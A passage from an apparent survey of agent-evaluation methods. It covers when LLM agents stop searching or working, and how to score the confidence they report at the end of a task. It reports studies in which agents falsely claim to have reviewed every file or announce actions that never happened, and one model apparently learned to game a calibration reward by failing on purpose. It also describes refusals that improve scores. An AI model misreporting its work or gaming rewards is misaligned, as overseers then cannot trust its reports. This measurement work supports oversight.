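One episode can contain several of these errors. An agent that reads half the files and reports a complete review has stopped too early and made a false claim. Each error therefore needs its own rate and denominator. For example, one rate could measure the share of impossible tasks that the agent fails to identify as impossible, and another the share of solvable tasks that it needlessly refuses.

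*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports both of those rates for planning puzzles. Agents recognized that a puzzle was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and at least 13 of the 32 came from a single puzzle, in which no gripper can pick up a ball. They wrongly declared a solvable puzzle impossible in 1 of 1,440 episodes, but this isn't much of an achievement, since an agent that never declared a puzzle impossible would make no such errors. CAR-bench also tests whether agents recognize impossible tasks, but in conversation.

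Agents can also fail to stop after they succeed. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents that move through an environment have to report when they have reached their goal. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but didn't report it in 201 of them, usually because it kept navigating. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only four such episodes. Agents also reported success too early, sometimes before making any progress. The experiment can't show whether those agents misjudged their progress or used the report as a default way to stop.

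### Answering now or paying for one more step

The rule for asking a question, that its value must exceed its cost, applies to any further step. Suppose an agent could answer a question from memory and be right with probability m. It could also search a source first, at a cost of c per call. If the source works with probability p, and a working source yields the answer on a given call with probability u, the gain from one more call is

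gain = p × u × (1 − m) − c

The factor (1 − m) is there because a search helps only when the answer from memory would have been wrong.

Now suppose that 30% of sources are dead and return nothing useful, and that a live source returns a useless result 40% of the time and the answer 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after n useless results in a row,

P(dead) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4ⁿ)

Let the memory answer be right 35% of the time and each call cost 0.06.

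| Useless results so far | Probability that the source is dead | Gain from one more call | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | +0.213 | Search |
| 1 | 0.52 | +0.128 | Search |
| 2 | 0.73 | +0.046 | Search |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.009 | Answer from memory |

The agent should stop after the third useless result. Looking one step ahead gives the best policy here, though it was slightly wrong in the refund example. Each further useless result makes the source look worse, so if a call isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making later.

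The right stopping point also depends on how accurately the agent can answer from memory. If its memory were right only 10% of the time, a fourth call would still be worthwhile. To say that an agent searched too long, an evaluator therefore has to measure how often it would have been right without searching.

Abraham Wald worked out the statistical theory of such decisions in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His test weighs the evidence after each observation and ends as soon as it is strong enough for either hypothesis, whereas an ordinary test fixes the number of observations in advance. In the example, a useless result is 2.5 times as likely from a dead source as from a live one (1 / 0.4), so each one multiplies the odds that the source is dead by 2.5. Three useless results raise the odds from 0.43 to 1.07, 2.68 and then 6.70, and the agent should stop once they pass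 5.5. That limit comes from the costs, whereas Wald based his limits on the error rates the tester would accept.

### A mix in which both extremes lose

The same figures show that the agent that looks best can depend on the choice of test sources. The table gives the average score for each of three policies, with 1 point for a correct answer.

| Policy | All sources dead | All sources live | 30% dead |
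|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory at once | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Answer from memory after three useless results | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Search up to eight times, never answer from memory | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Stopping immediately will look like the best policy if an evaluator tests only dead sources, and never giving up will look best if all the sources are live. The middle policy beats both when between about 5% and 74% of the sources are dead.

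This mix still can't show that an agent responds to what it finds. An agent that always answers at its fourth move, unless it has already found the answer, behaves the same as one that answers after three useless results. To tell them apart, the test must include some sources that recover after a while and others that start well and then fail.

### Agents that call a source useless and keep using it

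*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind built from HotpotQA questions. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts, and the agent had eight actions, including its final answer. To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced the search result with a paragraph from another question. They gave equal weight to six conditions: a source that always works, one that always fails, three that recover after one, two or three failures, and one that works twice and then fails.

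The researchers also needed to know what the agent thought of each result. They copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the last result was useful, and discarded the reply so that it couldn't influence the run. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The agents weren't simply calling everything useless, because most of them recognized a relevant paragraph as useful in 77% to 98% of cases. (Qwen2.5-7B managed only 57%.)

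After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents in the study answered at most 7% of the time, and otherwise they mostly searched until they ran out of actions. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on 1 of 284, although it got 114 right when forced to answer at that point. For the three smallest models, answering then would have succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time.

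When the researchers asked the models to estimate their chances of success, some overestimated and others underestimated. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering, so expecting the source to recover may not fully explain why the agents continued.

### Equal steps, different evidence

When a source fails from the start, an agent that has seen more failures has also taken more actions. Comparing how often agents answer after four or five failures with how often they answer after one or two therefore can't show on its own whether they respond to evidence. An agent that always answers at its sixth action would appear to be responding to the failures.

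Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of equal length. After four results, one agent might have judged all of them useless. Another might have found the second one useful and the others useless. Both have just seen a useless result and have the same number of actions left. The time-matched contrast is

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

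where "useful" and "useless" are the agent's own judgments. An agent that goes by the clock treats the two histories alike, so its Δ is zero. So does an agent that waits for the deadline, provided the last action is left out, as it was in the study. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up answers more often in the first history, which makes Δ positive. A negative Δ means that the agent is more likely to answer once it has found something useful, which can be perfectly reasonable.

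The researchers checked the measure on simulated agents whose rules they knew.

| Simulated agent | Late minus early failures | Time-matched contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers at the sixth action | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Answers at the deadline | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| Answers after seven useless results in a row | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows that, with eight actions, an agent that waits for seven useless results before stopping looks the same as one that waits for the deadline. A zero in a short test therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignores the evidence.

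The next table covers the four open models. Success is the average over the six conditions. "Told the budget" means the prompt stated the number of actions, permitted an answer from memory and warned that an unanswered question counts as wrong. Under the enforced rule, after five useless judgments in a row, the harness allowed the agent no action except answering.

| Model | Success: unaided / told the budget / enforced rule | Δ: unaided / told the budget / enforced rule |
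|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% / 33% / 24% | −0.11 / −0.18 / +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% / 31% / 33% | −0.02 / −0.10 / +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% / 46% / 47% | −0.06 / −0.20 / +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% / 58% / 57% | −0.07 / 0.00 / +0.33 |

Stating the budget gives about the same success as enforcing the rule, and much higher success for Qwen2.5-7B, but the contrasts show that the agents told the budget weren't stopping because useless results had accumulated. In a separate analysis that allowed for the effect of earlier useful results, each additional useless judgment lowered the unaided agent's chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points in the three smallest models. Under the enforced rule, it raised that chance by 15 to 17 points.

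### Doubling the budget

When the researchers raised the budget from eight actions to sixteen, the three smallest models that knew their budget typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth on a failing source. They made about twice as many calls without succeeding more often; Qwen3-8B's success rate on that source went from 20% to 18%. Under the enforced rule, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models typically answered at the sixth action with either budget. Qwen2.5-7B typically answered at the second, because even unaided it often gave up after a single useless result.

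Evaluators can test whether the turn cap determines when an agent stops, without recording judgments, by doubling the cap on a task with an unavailable source. If the agent then takes twice as many turns to answer, it is stopping because of the cap.

Other prompts did little better at tying stops to evidence. Adding the five-result rule to the prompt produced a positive Δ in only two of the four open models, and both values were small (+0.09 and +0.08). Showing agents a running count of their useless judgments didn't help the three models tested. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode answered from memory on 97% of questions with a dead source, up from 11%. But it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions whose source recovered after two failures.

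Stopping based on the evidence doesn't guarantee the best score, though. When told in the prompt that each call would lose it 0.05 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. It succeeded on 66% of 200 questions, compared with 61% under the enforced rule and 52% unaided. Only the runs with the stated penalty had fixes for badly formatted replies, which may explain part of their lead.

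### What the enforced rule adds

The enforced rule produces a positive Δ by design, so a better test is whether it improves results. With the rule, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the three smallest models, the rule also beat a version that acted on randomly timed "useless" signals, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. When the source recovered or never failed, 18 of 20 comparisons ruled out a loss of more than five points.

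The rule needs three to five extra judgment calls per question. In three of the four open models, a keyword search of the agent's written reasoning could replace those calls with almost no loss of success. The search didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down a judgment.

The threshold of five came from 100 practice questions and suits sources that recover after at most three failures. When the source recovered after exactly five failures, the rule stopped the agent just before continuing would have helped, and success fell by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. A team adopting such a rule would need to know how long outages last in its own sources.

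### How far the result extends

Zhang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the test runs but didn't register them independently. They defined Δ after seeing earlier results on the same questions, so they tested it again on 300 new ones. All 19 predictions held. Δ stayed below zero for the unaided models and reached +0.30 to +0.35 under the rule, which raised success by 3.0 to 6.1 points. The pattern also appeared in fact-checking tasks from FEVER, where the gains were larger, at 12.9 to 20.1 points, because a guess between two labels is right half the time.

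Claude Sonnet 5 did better than the other agents. The researchers hadn't saved its individual judgments, so they compared a source that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result, again at equal steps. Sonnet answered 12 percentage points more often after the longer failure (95% interval 5 to 18 points), while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such increase. But on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule took effect, Sonnet without the rule had used up its budget. The rule raised Sonnet's success on a dead source from 40% to 51%. Sonnet's average gain over the six conditions was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance because there were only 100 questions.

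Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and no episode had more than 16 actions. Sonnet's result suggests that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but the study is too small to show how much less. The artificial failures were easy to recognize. When the replacement paragraphs were on the right topic, agents judged 84% to 97% of them useless, but still answered after only 2% to 23% of runs of five results. Plausible false results are a different problem because an agent that believes them has no run of useless results to count.

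Answering from memory is also a better fallback for trivia than for most agents' work. A refund agent can't get a customer's order from its training data, so if the order system is down, it should ask her which kettle she bought or hand the case over. An evaluator would have to count either action as stopping too.

### Training an agent to stop gathering information

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that copying good stopping points isn't enough to teach a model when to stop. They used simulated medical interviews in which a 3-billion-parameter model decided after each question and answer whether to continue. Once it stopped, a separate model made the diagnosis. After ordinary fine-tuning on labelled interviews, the first model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said.

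CaRT removes that shortcut by training on pairs of interviews. It finds an interview in which one answer raises the diagnostic success rate by at least 50%, and labels that point "stop". It then replaces only the last exchange with another question that leaves the success rate below 30%, and labels the result "continue". The two interviews have the same length, so the model has to learn from their content. GPT-4o writes an explanation of each decision.

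The evaluation compared each model with a fixed stopping rule, a baseline that would suit other agents too. For each model, the researchers calculated the average number of questions it asked before stopping, then measured how well it would have done by always stopping after that many. The untrained model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one did about as well as the fixed rule, so choosing when to stop added almost nothing to their performance. CaRT did better than the fixed rule, though its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training data didn't cover. The other two models did worse than the rule on those conditions.

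The evidence for the pairs is stronger than the evidence for the explanations. Adding explanations improved stopping in the interviews, but in a direct test of whether an interview contained enough information, accuracy was 85% without them and 66% with them. Liu and colleagues point to a classifier trained on the models' internal representations, which scored 77% with explanations and 65% without. But its test set had only about 30 interviews, and the error margins overlap widely.

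Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to address models that stop searching too early or too late. Their program scored how new and useful each search result was. After several low scores in a row, it sent the model a message to stop searching. If the model tried to stop after several high scores while still giving the correct answer too little weight, the program sent a message to search once more. These messages disappeared by the end of training. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 41.1% accuracy, compared with 38.0% without this part of the training.

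Better accuracy doesn't show that the model learned to use the evidence to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues tested Search-R1, an earlier search agent trained by reinforcement learning, along with other agents. With a dead source, Search-R1 answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole search budget on 45%. At the same number of steps, it was no more likely to answer when the source had been failing for longer.

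### Reporting work that wasn't done

An agent can also stop too early and hide it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. All the files fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, yet agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. The table shows how 100 runs ended for each of four models.

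| Model | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok left the user unaware that files had gone unread in 62 of its 82 incomplete runs (76%), compared with 36 of 61 (59%) for Opus 5, yet it would look the most honest if evaluators counted only explicit false claims. Across all models, 80% of incomplete reviews either made an explicit false claim or left the user unaware of the unread files. Those files mattered, because agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

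Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims in failed τ²-Bench episodes. In 45% of the airline failures, 47% of the retail failures and 3% of the telecom failures, the agent announced in its last message an action that hadn't taken place. The telecom figure may be lower because the customer there also has tools and can see whether the fault is fixed. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

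Language-model judges were poor at catching false claims of success. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge set-up identified the false one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success.

### Making the harness approve the ending

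Some harnesses don't let the agent decide alone that it has finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a gate that requires a certificate linking every claim in the answer to evidence in the log. A program then recomputes the claimed values. In the main comparison, the gate allowed none of 66 premature, unsupported endings, while a controller without it allowed 40 of 66. The zero is expected, because the gate blocks what the measure counts. The number of properly supported completions didn't fall (97 of 132 with the gate, 92 without it), so the gate wasn't simply blocking everything.

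Research agents have no such certificate, because nobody knows in advance what a complete search would find. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an agent improve the fire component of an ecosystem model. With a detailed prompt, the agent tended to settle on the first defensible idea and write its report. They then added an outside loop that monitored the run, sent the evidence to a judge and could reopen the work after the agent had stopped. In one run, the loop prevented the agent from finishing with a candidate whose score was within noise of the starting model's. In another, it made the agent go through combinations it had not tried, and the conclusion was still to keep the starting model.

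These are individual runs, so they show that an outside loop can prolong a search but not how often the extra work is worthwhile. In the second run, the agent may even have been right to stop the first time, if the added assurance didn't justify another pass. The judge also used the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, and could miss the same errors. A fuller test would include runs in which the agent had already found the best available answer. Without them, a loop that restarted the search after every stop would look just as effective at preventing early stops.

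## Scoring the confidence an agent reports at the end of a task

An outside loop that can reopen finished work needs a way to choose which work to reopen. The easiest signal to obtain is the agent's own estimate of the probability that it succeeded. An agent that reports 70% has made a forecast, which evaluators can score with established statistical methods rather than mark true or false, as they would a claim to have read every file.

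### Asking for the number

"How confident are you?" has no answer that an outcome could confirm or refute. The evaluator has to settle five points before the first run:

- Event: the question should name what the outcome check tests, such as "the shop has refunded order A and nothing else". On an impossible task, the event is that the episode ends as it should, so a correct refusal counts as a success.
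- Moment: the agent can answer before it starts, or after it finishes but before it learns the outcome.
- Scale: the answer should be a probability from 0% to 100%. "Fairly sure" leaves the reader to guess the number.
- Respondent: either the agent that did the work answers, or a separate reviewer that reads the record.
- Missing reports: the evaluator needs a rule for replies without a number. Counting them as 50% is a neutral choice. Leaving them out favours an agent that omits the number whenever it is unsure.

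The confidence question should be worded the same way for every agent. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models how long a task would take them, and replacing "complete" with "finish" shifted one model's forecasts by 11% and another's by 7%. The models also gave estimates three to four times as long when asked about a skilled human instead of themselves, so the question should say who is doing the work.

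Neither the agent nor a separate reviewer is clearly better at judging the finished work. The agent remembers what it did, but *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. A separate reviewer hasn't committed to those actions, but its errors depend on whose work it is reviewing. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three models reviewed patches (proposed code changes) that 35 coding agents had written for 250 software issues. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted 66% of the patches that had failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. GPT-6 Sol's rate ranged from 2% for one agent to 69% for another, so an evaluator can't measure a reviewer's error rate on one agent's work and assume it holds for another's.

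### Three scores for ten episodes

Let c be the confidence the agent reports at the end of an episode, and let y be 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if not. We sort the n episodes into bins of similar confidence. Bin k has nₖ episodes, with average confidence cₖ and success rate yₖ. The overall success rate is ȳ.

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |cₖ − yₖ|

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (c − y)²

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

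A pair consists of one success and one failure, and the ranking is correct if the success has the higher confidence. The Brier score also splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ / n) × (cₖ − yₖ)², the penalty for numbers that are too high or too low;
- resolution = Σ (nₖ / n) × (yₖ − ȳ)², the credit for separating likely successes from likely failures;
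- uncertainty = ȳ × (1 − ȳ), which depends only on how often the agent succeeds.

The split is exact if all the episodes in a bin have the same confidence.

Suppose an agent reports 0.9 confidence in five episodes and succeeds in three of them, then reports 0.6 in five more and succeeds in two. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.3 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. Reliability is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.065. The success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 each differ by 0.1 from the overall 0.5, so resolution is 0.01, and uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is 0.065 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.305. Five successes and five failures make 25 success–failure pairs. The agent reports higher confidence for the success in 9 pairs, higher confidence for the failure in 4, and equal confidence in 12. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

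| Reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4, after correction | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

An agent that always reports 0.5 gets a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original agent, although its reports can't help a user decide which episodes to trust. The last row keeps the original agent's ranking of episodes but replaces each reported number with the actual success rate of the episodes that received it. This gives the best Brier score of the three, so the original reports did contain some information about which episodes succeeded, even though the numbers were poorly calibrated.

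AUROC, by contrast, does not detect uniform overconfidence, because a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AUROC can also be high just because an agent recognizes hard tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent's reported confidence against actual outcomes and found that the agent learned earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts. Knowing which tasks the agent will fail helps a shop decide which requests to hand to a person. To choose between two attempts at the same request, the shop would need an AUROC computed only from pairs of runs of the same task.

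### Bins and small samples

With few episodes, even a perfectly calibrated agent gets a positive ECE by chance. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time when it reported 0.9 and 60% of the time when it reported 0.6, sets of ten such episodes would have an average ECE of 0.14, and about one set in five would have an ECE of 0.25 or more. The example's ECE is therefore weak evidence that the agent is miscalibrated.

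ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose four of the five episodes at 0.6 had succeeded instead of two. With two bins, ECE would still be 0.25. With one wide bin, the agent's overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.6 would nearly cancel, and ECE would be |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.05. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal numbers of episodes, can change which method ranks first. The unsplit Brier score needs no bins, so reporting it beside ECE guards against bins that happen to make ECE low.

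Several runs of one task are not independent evidence, because an agent that misjudges a task will probably misjudge it every time. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs when it computes its margins of error.

### Correcting the scale

Recalibration maps each reported number to a more accurate one, using episodes with known outcomes. Platt scaling does this with two fitted constants, a and b:

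log(c′ / (1 − c′)) = a × log(c / (1 − c)) + b

In the ten-episode example, a = 0.45 and b = −0.59 turn a reported confidence of 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.4. Temperature scaling leaves out b, so it can pull numbers towards 0.5 but never across it, as turning 0.6 into 0.4 would require. It therefore works poorly for an agent that reports high confidence and mostly fails. Neither method changes AUROC when a is positive, because both preserve the order of the reports.

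The evaluator should fit the correction's constants on some tasks and score the corrected confidence on others, as *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) does. The correction goes out of date when the agent or its tasks change.

### A hundred programming tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether language models can forecast an agent's success. Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and a fresh copy of the same model estimated the chance of success under one of three conditions. In the first, it gave its estimate before the task, when it saw the description and could read the code. In the second, it gave its estimate after the task and also saw the finished patch. In the third, it saw the patch and was told to look for bugs before giving a number. It could never run the code or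 the tests.

Each cell in the last three rows gives the before-task, after-task and bug-finding results in that order.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |
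| Brier score | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.77 / 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.34 / 0.36 / 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident under every condition. Using only the models' success rates as the confidence for every task would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than any result in the table.

Before-task estimates ranked the tasks slightly better than after-task ones for all three models, although the forecaster had seen less. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the forecaster estimated 45% before the task because it doubted that anyone could know the exact setting required. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The pattern may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for GPT's after-task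 AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.70 and the other intervals are about as wide.

The bug-finding prompt roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52, and gave the lowest ECE for every model. Part of the improvement came from lower estimates overall. GPT's estimates fell by 0.12 on failed patches and 0.11 on successful ones, so the prompt didn't help distinguish between them. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary after-task estimates brought ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The 0.01 is probably too low, because the scaling constants were probably fitted on the same tasks. Even a forecaster who always gave the true success rate would average an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks. Platt scaling still compares well with the bug-finding prompt's 0.30.

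The prompt lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more on failed patches than on successful ones (0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini, 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude), which no rescaling could do. But neither difference is statistically significant, and Gemini had only 22 successes.

### How much of the gap faulty tests could explain

The study came out five months before OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and judged about 30% of its public tasks to be broken. The reviewers estimated whether a patch was correct, but patches were scored on whether they passed the hidden tests. If the tests reject correct patches, some of the apparent overconfidence is due to the benchmark.

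To estimate roughly how large the effect could be, we assume that 30 of the 100 tasks are broken and that no patch passes them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Success as scored | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success on the 70 sound tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Success if all 30 rejected patches were correct | 65% | 52% | 57% |

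The third row is the more reasonable correction, and it leaves gaps of 22 to 46 points. The last row assumes the extreme case, that the models solved every broken task. That would explain nearly all of Claude's gap and most of GPT's, but only a little over half of Gemini's. Even the third row may correct too much, because some broken tasks have lax tests that pass incomplete code. Faulty tests therefore probably explain part of the overconfidence, but not most of it. They also mislabel some successes and failures, so the true AUROC values may be somewhat higher than measured.

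*Frozen Judges* offers indirect evidence from SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark. Its reviewers accepted failed patches 38 to 48 percentage points more often when no other agent had solved the issue than when every other agent had. The tests for issues that no agent solves may reject good patches, in which case the reviewers were right to accept them. Or mistakes on hard issues may be harder to spot. The paper lists both faulty labels and task difficulty among the possible causes.

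Other ways of deciding success have errors too. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) takes some of its outcome labels from a language-model judge that agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so the judge's errors could account for a calibration gap of a few points in its results.

### Later agents

The problem persists with newer models. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) collected episodes from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model MiniMax-M3 on harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified (programming), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) and SkillsBench (long tasks that use written skills). Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8 27B, read the record of each finished episode and estimated the chance that the agent had succeeded.

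| | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly: ECE / AUROC | 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, asked directly: ECE / AUROC | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, token probabilities: ECE / AUROC | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, claim by claim: ECE / AUROC | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

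GPT-5.6 Sol's ECE is much lower on programming than on office work mainly because the agents succeeded more often on programming. The difference has little to do with the reviewer's judgment, since a reviewer that answered 95% every time would get almost the same ECEs (0.22, 0.56 and 0.46). ECEs from benchmarks with different success rates therefore shouldn't be compared directly. Flaws in SWE-bench also can't fully explain the overconfidence, because it appears in the office and skills results too.

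The third method uses the probabilities that Qwen assigns to the words of the agent's final action. On SWE-bench Verified, its average confidence of 0.69 is close to the success rate of 0.73, which gives a low ECE. But like the hypothetical agent that always says 0.5, it ranks the episodes no better than chance.

In the last method, which King and colleagues propose, a model splits "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, attaches evidence from the record to each one, estimates each claim's probability separately and multiplies the results. Multiplying lowers the final probability, which helps against overconfidence. The ranking hardly improved over asking directly, and it got worse on SWE-bench Verified. The Brier scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 are about what you would get by predicting the agents' success rate for every episode. The method's advantage is that it reaches these scores without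 past outcomes, and it costs only 4 to 7 cents per episode with Qwen.

Agents that report their own confidence are overconfident, as separate reviewers are. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents finished long tasks with an average confidence of 65% but a success rate of 31%. The ECE of 0.34 equals the gap between those two figures, so the agents were not underconfident in any bin.

### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

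The kind of tool an agent uses seems to affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three set-ups: without tools, with tools and instructions for using them, and after reinforcement learning with the tools. They compared its average confidence across the set-ups on questions it got wrong in all three.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
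|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because every search question was factual and every code question mathematical. The effect of code is also modest in practice, since a model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

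They then trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to report better numbers. One reward was

R = y − (c − y)²

An answer given with 0% confidence receives a reward of 0 whether it is right or wrong, so an agent can avoid any penalty by failing and predicting the failure. The 3-billion-parameter model appears to have learned to do this. On Natural Questions, its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94, but its accuracy dropped from 43% to 22%, which calibration scores alone would not show. A second reward, which always gave at least 1 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, kept accuracy at 46% but brought ECE down only to 0.30.

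### Separate scores for each condition

Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence in every episode. It succeeds in 95% of the tasks with complete information, 70% of those with a missing detail and 45% of those with a misleading tool result. If the three kinds of task are equally common, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Calculated separately, the ECEs are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, because the agent is underconfident when information is complete and overconfident when a tool result is misleading. Evaluators should therefore report calibration for each condition as well as overall, and a correction fitted on tasks with complete information shouldn't be trusted on the others. The same limit applies to calibration figures from a single condition, such as those Deng and colleagues measured on ambiguous questions.

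An agent can be calibrated within a condition only if it can tell which condition it is in. If two statuses in a delivery record are swapped but the record looks ordinary, an agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time has good reason to report 95% confidence, and it will be overconfident in every such episode. A fairer test compares each altered task with its complete version. If removing the order number lowers success from 90% to 50% while average confidence falls only from 92% to 88%, the agent's confidence has barely responded to the missing information. This comparison makes most sense for gaps and errors that a careful reader of the record could notice.

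Refusals and questions can change which episodes are scored. If the agent in the ten-episode example had declined the two tasks it failed while reporting 0.9 confidence, and the evaluator scored only the other eight, the Brier score would improve from 0.305 to 0.179. That improvement is deserved if the two tasks were impossible, but otherwise the agent has improved its score by doing less work.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, scores only the responses in which the model didn't refuse. GPT-5 Nano has a Brier score of 0.133 on 488 such responses, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.145 on 600. If each of Nano's 112 unscored responses counted as a report of 50%, its score would be 0.155, worse than Sonnet's. Neither treatment is obviously right, but readers can judge if a report gives the number of unscored episodes next to the score.

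An agent that asks a question and gets an answer has most of the information that was missing from the task, so its final confidence is easier to get right than that of an agent that guessed. Evaluators can account for this by reporting calibration separately for episodes with and without an answered question. An episode that ends on an unanswered question has no result for the agent to forecast, so these episodes need a separate count.

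### Acting on the number

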